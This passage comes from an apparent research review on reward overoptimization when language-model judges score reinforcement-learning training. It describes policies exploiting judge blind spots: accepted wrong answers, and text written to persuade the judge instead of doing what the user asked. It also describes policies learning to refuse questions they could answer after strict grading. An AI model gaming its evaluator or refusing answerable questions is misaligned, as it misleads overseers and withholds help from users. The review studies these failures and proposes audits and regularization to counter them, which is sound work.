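One theory is that the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how fast a policy exploits its judge, and another is that the judge's own quality does. Wang planned two comparisons for which the theories predict different results, and both results contradicted the gap theory. In one, the 0.5B policy with the 3B judge reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5B policy with the 7B judge, despite having a larger gap.

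The statistics across all 12 pairings are less decisive. The final fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial AUC (its ability to score right answers above wrong ones) and −0.30 with the gap. But the gap measure is built from the judge's AUC, and the interval for the difference between the correlations reaches zero. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved problems about as well as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the policies they supervise.

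Within each model family, the larger judge accepted fewer of the policy's errors, but judges of similar size differed widely between families. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the final fooled fractions were 0.37 for Qwen2.5, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Wang's judges gave their verdicts without reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges with and without reasoning on general requests, where no program can check the response. They used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, from 0 to 9, on about 164,000 examples. Some of the small judges also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. They then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, using each small judge as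 the reward.

Policies trained with judges that did not reason showed clear overoptimization. Most eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 while their scores from the gold judge fell sharply. Increasing the training judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters delayed the fall and raised the peak gold score, but every policy had declined badly by the end. Giving the 14B judge a rubric that the gold judge had written for each request did not prevent the decline either.

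The gold scores kept rising during training against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set would not have predicted this. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly better than the 4B reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect), but training against it produced policies that the gold judge scored much lower.

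Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently avoided doing what the user had asked and instead wrote text that persuaded the judge to rate the response highly. The gold judge also rated these responses highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. GPT-4.1 favored the policy too, giving it 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a chat benchmark, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

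The study therefore doesn't show that reasoning judges prevent overoptimization. A gold judge that is also a language model can share the weakness the policy has learned to exploit, in which case both judges' scores rise together. Reasoning helped the small judges imitate the gold judge more faithfully, but only when they had learned from its written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone led to the same decline as judges that didn't reason.

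### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and a policy can only exploit the ones it stumbles upon. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in a single number called exposure. If the policy writes $N$ responses per step, produces some type of bad answer with probability $\hat p$, and the judge accepts that type with probability $\mathrm{FPR}$ (its false-positive rate), then

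$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\,\mathrm{FPR}.$$

An error's exposure is the number of times per step that training rewards it. Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. An error that appears in 2% of them and gets past the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. One that appears in 1% and gets past the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The policy should learn the first error sooner, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

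Lyu and colleagues could not test this on natural errors because the kinds they studied were too rare, appearing in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They therefore fine-tuned the policy to produce 14 types of empty or irrelevant answer at controlled rates, then trained it on mathematics problems against seven judges that compared answers with a reference. In 12 of 36 runs, the policy learned to exploit at least one type. The first type exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest false-positive rate in 6 and the highest starting frequency in 2. In six further runs, they planted only two types, chosen so that the one with higher exposure ranked lower on one of the two factors that make up exposure. The policy exploited the type with higher exposure first in all six.

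A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether policies would exploit it. One judge, a verifier fine-tuned from another judge, was more accurate than the original on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%). But policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original, because it more often accepted certain empty answers.

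The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. The way GRPO calculates advantages explains why. The study's version divides by the sample standard deviation. If the judge accepts only one of eight responses, that response gets an advantage of 2.47, but if it accepts six, each gets only 0.54. On hard problems, a wrong answer that the judge accepts is often the only response in its group to receive a reward, so training reinforces it very strongly.

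The planted errors limit what these results show about ordinary training. Control runs without them showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only the first error to take hold. In several runs, another error with a higher false-positive rate later replaced it.

### What a policy learns from a judge or a jury

Wrongly rejecting a good answer can do as much damage as accepting a bad one. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering had the higher expected reward only when the answer was more likely than not to be accepted.

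The grading method varied across 814 runs. Some runs used an answer key. Others used judges, either at their default threshold or at a strict one that accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. A third type of run graded answers against the policy's own earlier ones. Before training, the policy answered each question 32 times. If at least 20 of those answers agreed, only that answer received a reward of 1; otherwise, only "I don't know" received any reward.

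The table gives results on new questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions. True reward is the score under the same rule, using the real answers, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two columns give the share of capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the policy could name before training but refused to name afterwards.

| Grader | True reward, Qwen | True reward, Llama | Capitals refused, Qwen | Capitals refused, Llama |
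|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 65.3 | 80.7 | – | – |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Judge shown the reference answer | 72.6 | 85.9 | 0% | 0% |
| The policy's own earlier answers | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, default threshold | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B judge, strict threshold | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

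The lenient judge accepted so many wrong answers that the policies trained against it never learned to abstain. The strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about former capitals, and Llama generalized from these rejections to answering "I don't know" to questions about capitals. When "I don't know" was blocked, Llama got 94% of the questions it had refused right, so it had not forgotten the answers.

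To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance edited the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and left the other training verdicts unchanged. With a grader as lenient overall as the answer key, Llama refused to answer 5% of the new questions about capitals of former states when all 12 verdicts were favourable, and 90% when none were.

A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, gave almost no protection. The two policies still lost 85% and 95% of these capitals because judges from different companies tended to reject the same correct answers.

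Knowledge of individual answers hardly carried over to new questions. Even with graders that could identify the correct answers, training corrected only about one extra answer per hundred. This helps explain why the policy's own earlier answers worked so well as a grader. Across six pairings of policy and dataset, training against them gave a true reward within 0.2 points, on average, of training against the answer key. They did worse on the one pairing where the policy was often confidently wrong, and finding a better cut-off there took some labelled questions. The experiments cover only short factual answers, so they don't show whether a judge's uncertainty affects essays or advice in the same way.

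### Checks before and during training

Both studies suggest audits that take little compute and can be run before training. To estimate exposure, a developer samples a few thousand responses from the starting policy, groups the bad ones by type and measures how often the judge accepts each type. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples, about 5% of what one training run generates. Yue and Vance suggest looking for blind spots by running the judge on answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, then counting rejections by topic. The policy may give up any topic that the judge mostly rejects.

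Held-out gold labels are essential during training, and there must be enough of them to detect a change. With 200 problems and an accuracy near 33%, the standard error is 3.3 points, so a real loss of 3 points would be undetectable. With 1,000 problems, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. An overall score can also hide a large loss in one category. Policies trained with the strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, slightly fewer than policies trained with equally strict random rejections (26.6), but they lost almost all of one category. The labels should therefore cover each important type of request separately.

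If the gold measure is a model, people still need to read some of the outputs. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, manual inspection revealed the problem. A second judge from another family adds some protection, but how much depends on the first judge's errors. When Wang gave Llama-3.2-3B wrong answers that the smallest Qwen judge had accepted, it accepted hardly any more than its usual share. It accepted more of the wrong answers that the larger Qwen judges had accepted.

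Early stopping limits the damage if the developer has a gold measure that shows when to stop. Under the 1.5B judge, the 0.5B policy peaked 1.5 points above its starting accuracy at step 20 and had lost 24 points by step 150. Stopping at step 20 would have avoided nearly all the harm but gained almost nothing. The training reward can't show when to stop because it keeps rising. In the reasoning-judge experiments, the gold judge's score would not have triggered a stop either.

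### KL penalties, gradient regularization and stronger judges

The evidence on KL penalties conflicts. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14B judge, and the policy overoptimized at every one. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found that one policy succeeded with a KL penalty and collapsed without one.

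The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how both results are possible. Suppose a bad answer scores 1 point more than the others, and the policy initially writes it once in 10,000 attempts. The best policy writes it 1.5% of the time with $\beta=0.2$ and 69% of the time with $\beta=0.1$. A penalty strong enough for one reward and policy can be far too weak for another, and a very strong penalty also prevents useful learning.

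Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization as an alternative. Let $J(\phi)$ be the average reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$. Training then maximizes

$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla J$ is large where a small change in the parameters would change the reward a lot. The idea is that a policy exploiting a scorer's quirk often sits on a narrow peak, where slightly different responses would score much worse, while good answers tend to form broader regions of high reward. In practice, the method computes the gradient twice, the second time after a small shift in the parameters, and uses the difference to steer away from steep regions. On one mathematics task, this raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost beside the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

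They tested it on GSM8K using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table shows test accuracy.

| Accuracy (%) | 0.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, rule-based reward | 1.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, rule-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 52.1 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
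| KL penalty | 24.2 | 44.2 | 55.5 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, training against the judge caused the larger policy's accuracy to collapse, even though the judge was given the right answer. Gradient regularization gave the best results in every column, but a rule-based check produced better policies than the judge under all three conditions.

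Gradient regularization also helped in a more open-ended task with a trained reward model. With early stopping, a 3-billion-parameter policy won 44.2% of comparisons against reference responses without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularization. GPT-4.1-nano provided the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged the final comparisons, so this result has the same weakness as any model-based gold measure.

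The method's theory assumes continuous actions, but a language model chooses among discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the penalty could favour a wrong answer if the scorer overrates a broad family of similar errors. Fluently written arithmetic mistakes might be one such family. Nobody has tested the method with a judge that isn't given a reference answer.

A better judge is the most direct remedy, and a larger one from the same model family usually helps. Giving the judge a reference answer can also help. In the experiments by Yue and Vance, a judge with the reference yielded 3.1 points more true reward than the policy's own earlier answers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 without it yielded 2.0 points more. But the collapse to 1.9% shows that a reference doesn't protect a weak judge. A higher score on a fixed test doesn't guarantee better training either, as the fine-tuned verifier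 and the 14B judge showed.

### How the two failures differ

Both kinds of reward push a policy towards a narrow set of high-scoring responses. Under a likelihood reward, the policy moves towards the text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability, so a false claim can score well if people often repeat it. A judge reward moves the policy towards responses that the judge scores too highly, which in the GSM8K runs were confident solutions with a wrong step.

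When the reward is a likelihood, useful signs of trouble include falling entropy, repeated phrases, changes in length and disappearing reasoning. Reasoning disappeared, for example, when log-probability rewards were used with long reference answers. These signs are much less useful for a judge. In one of Wang's pairings, the wrong answers that the judge accepted averaged 186 tokens and the others 183, so length would not have revealed the problem. The better test is to collect fresh wrong answers from the current policy and measure how many the judge accepts.

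Either reward can improve the policy early in training, so early improvement doesn't show which reward is safer. Training on the endogenous reward raised mathematics scores, for example, but the experiment didn't run long enough for quality to begin falling.

A direct comparison exists only for tasks with reference answers, where Zhou and colleagues found that the reference answer's probability worked about as well as a verifier model's verdict. For tasks without reference answers, none of the studies discussed here trains one policy on the likelihood of its own responses and another on a judge's verdicts, then scores both with the same gold labels. Yue and Vance come closest, because their reward uses the share of earlier samples that agree on an answer, which estimates the answer's probability across different wordings. But their reward turns that share into a yes-or-no verdict, and it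 comes from an instruction-tuned model. A fair experiment would also compare the policies at equal KL divergence from their starting point, since one reward might look safer only because it changes the policy more slowly.
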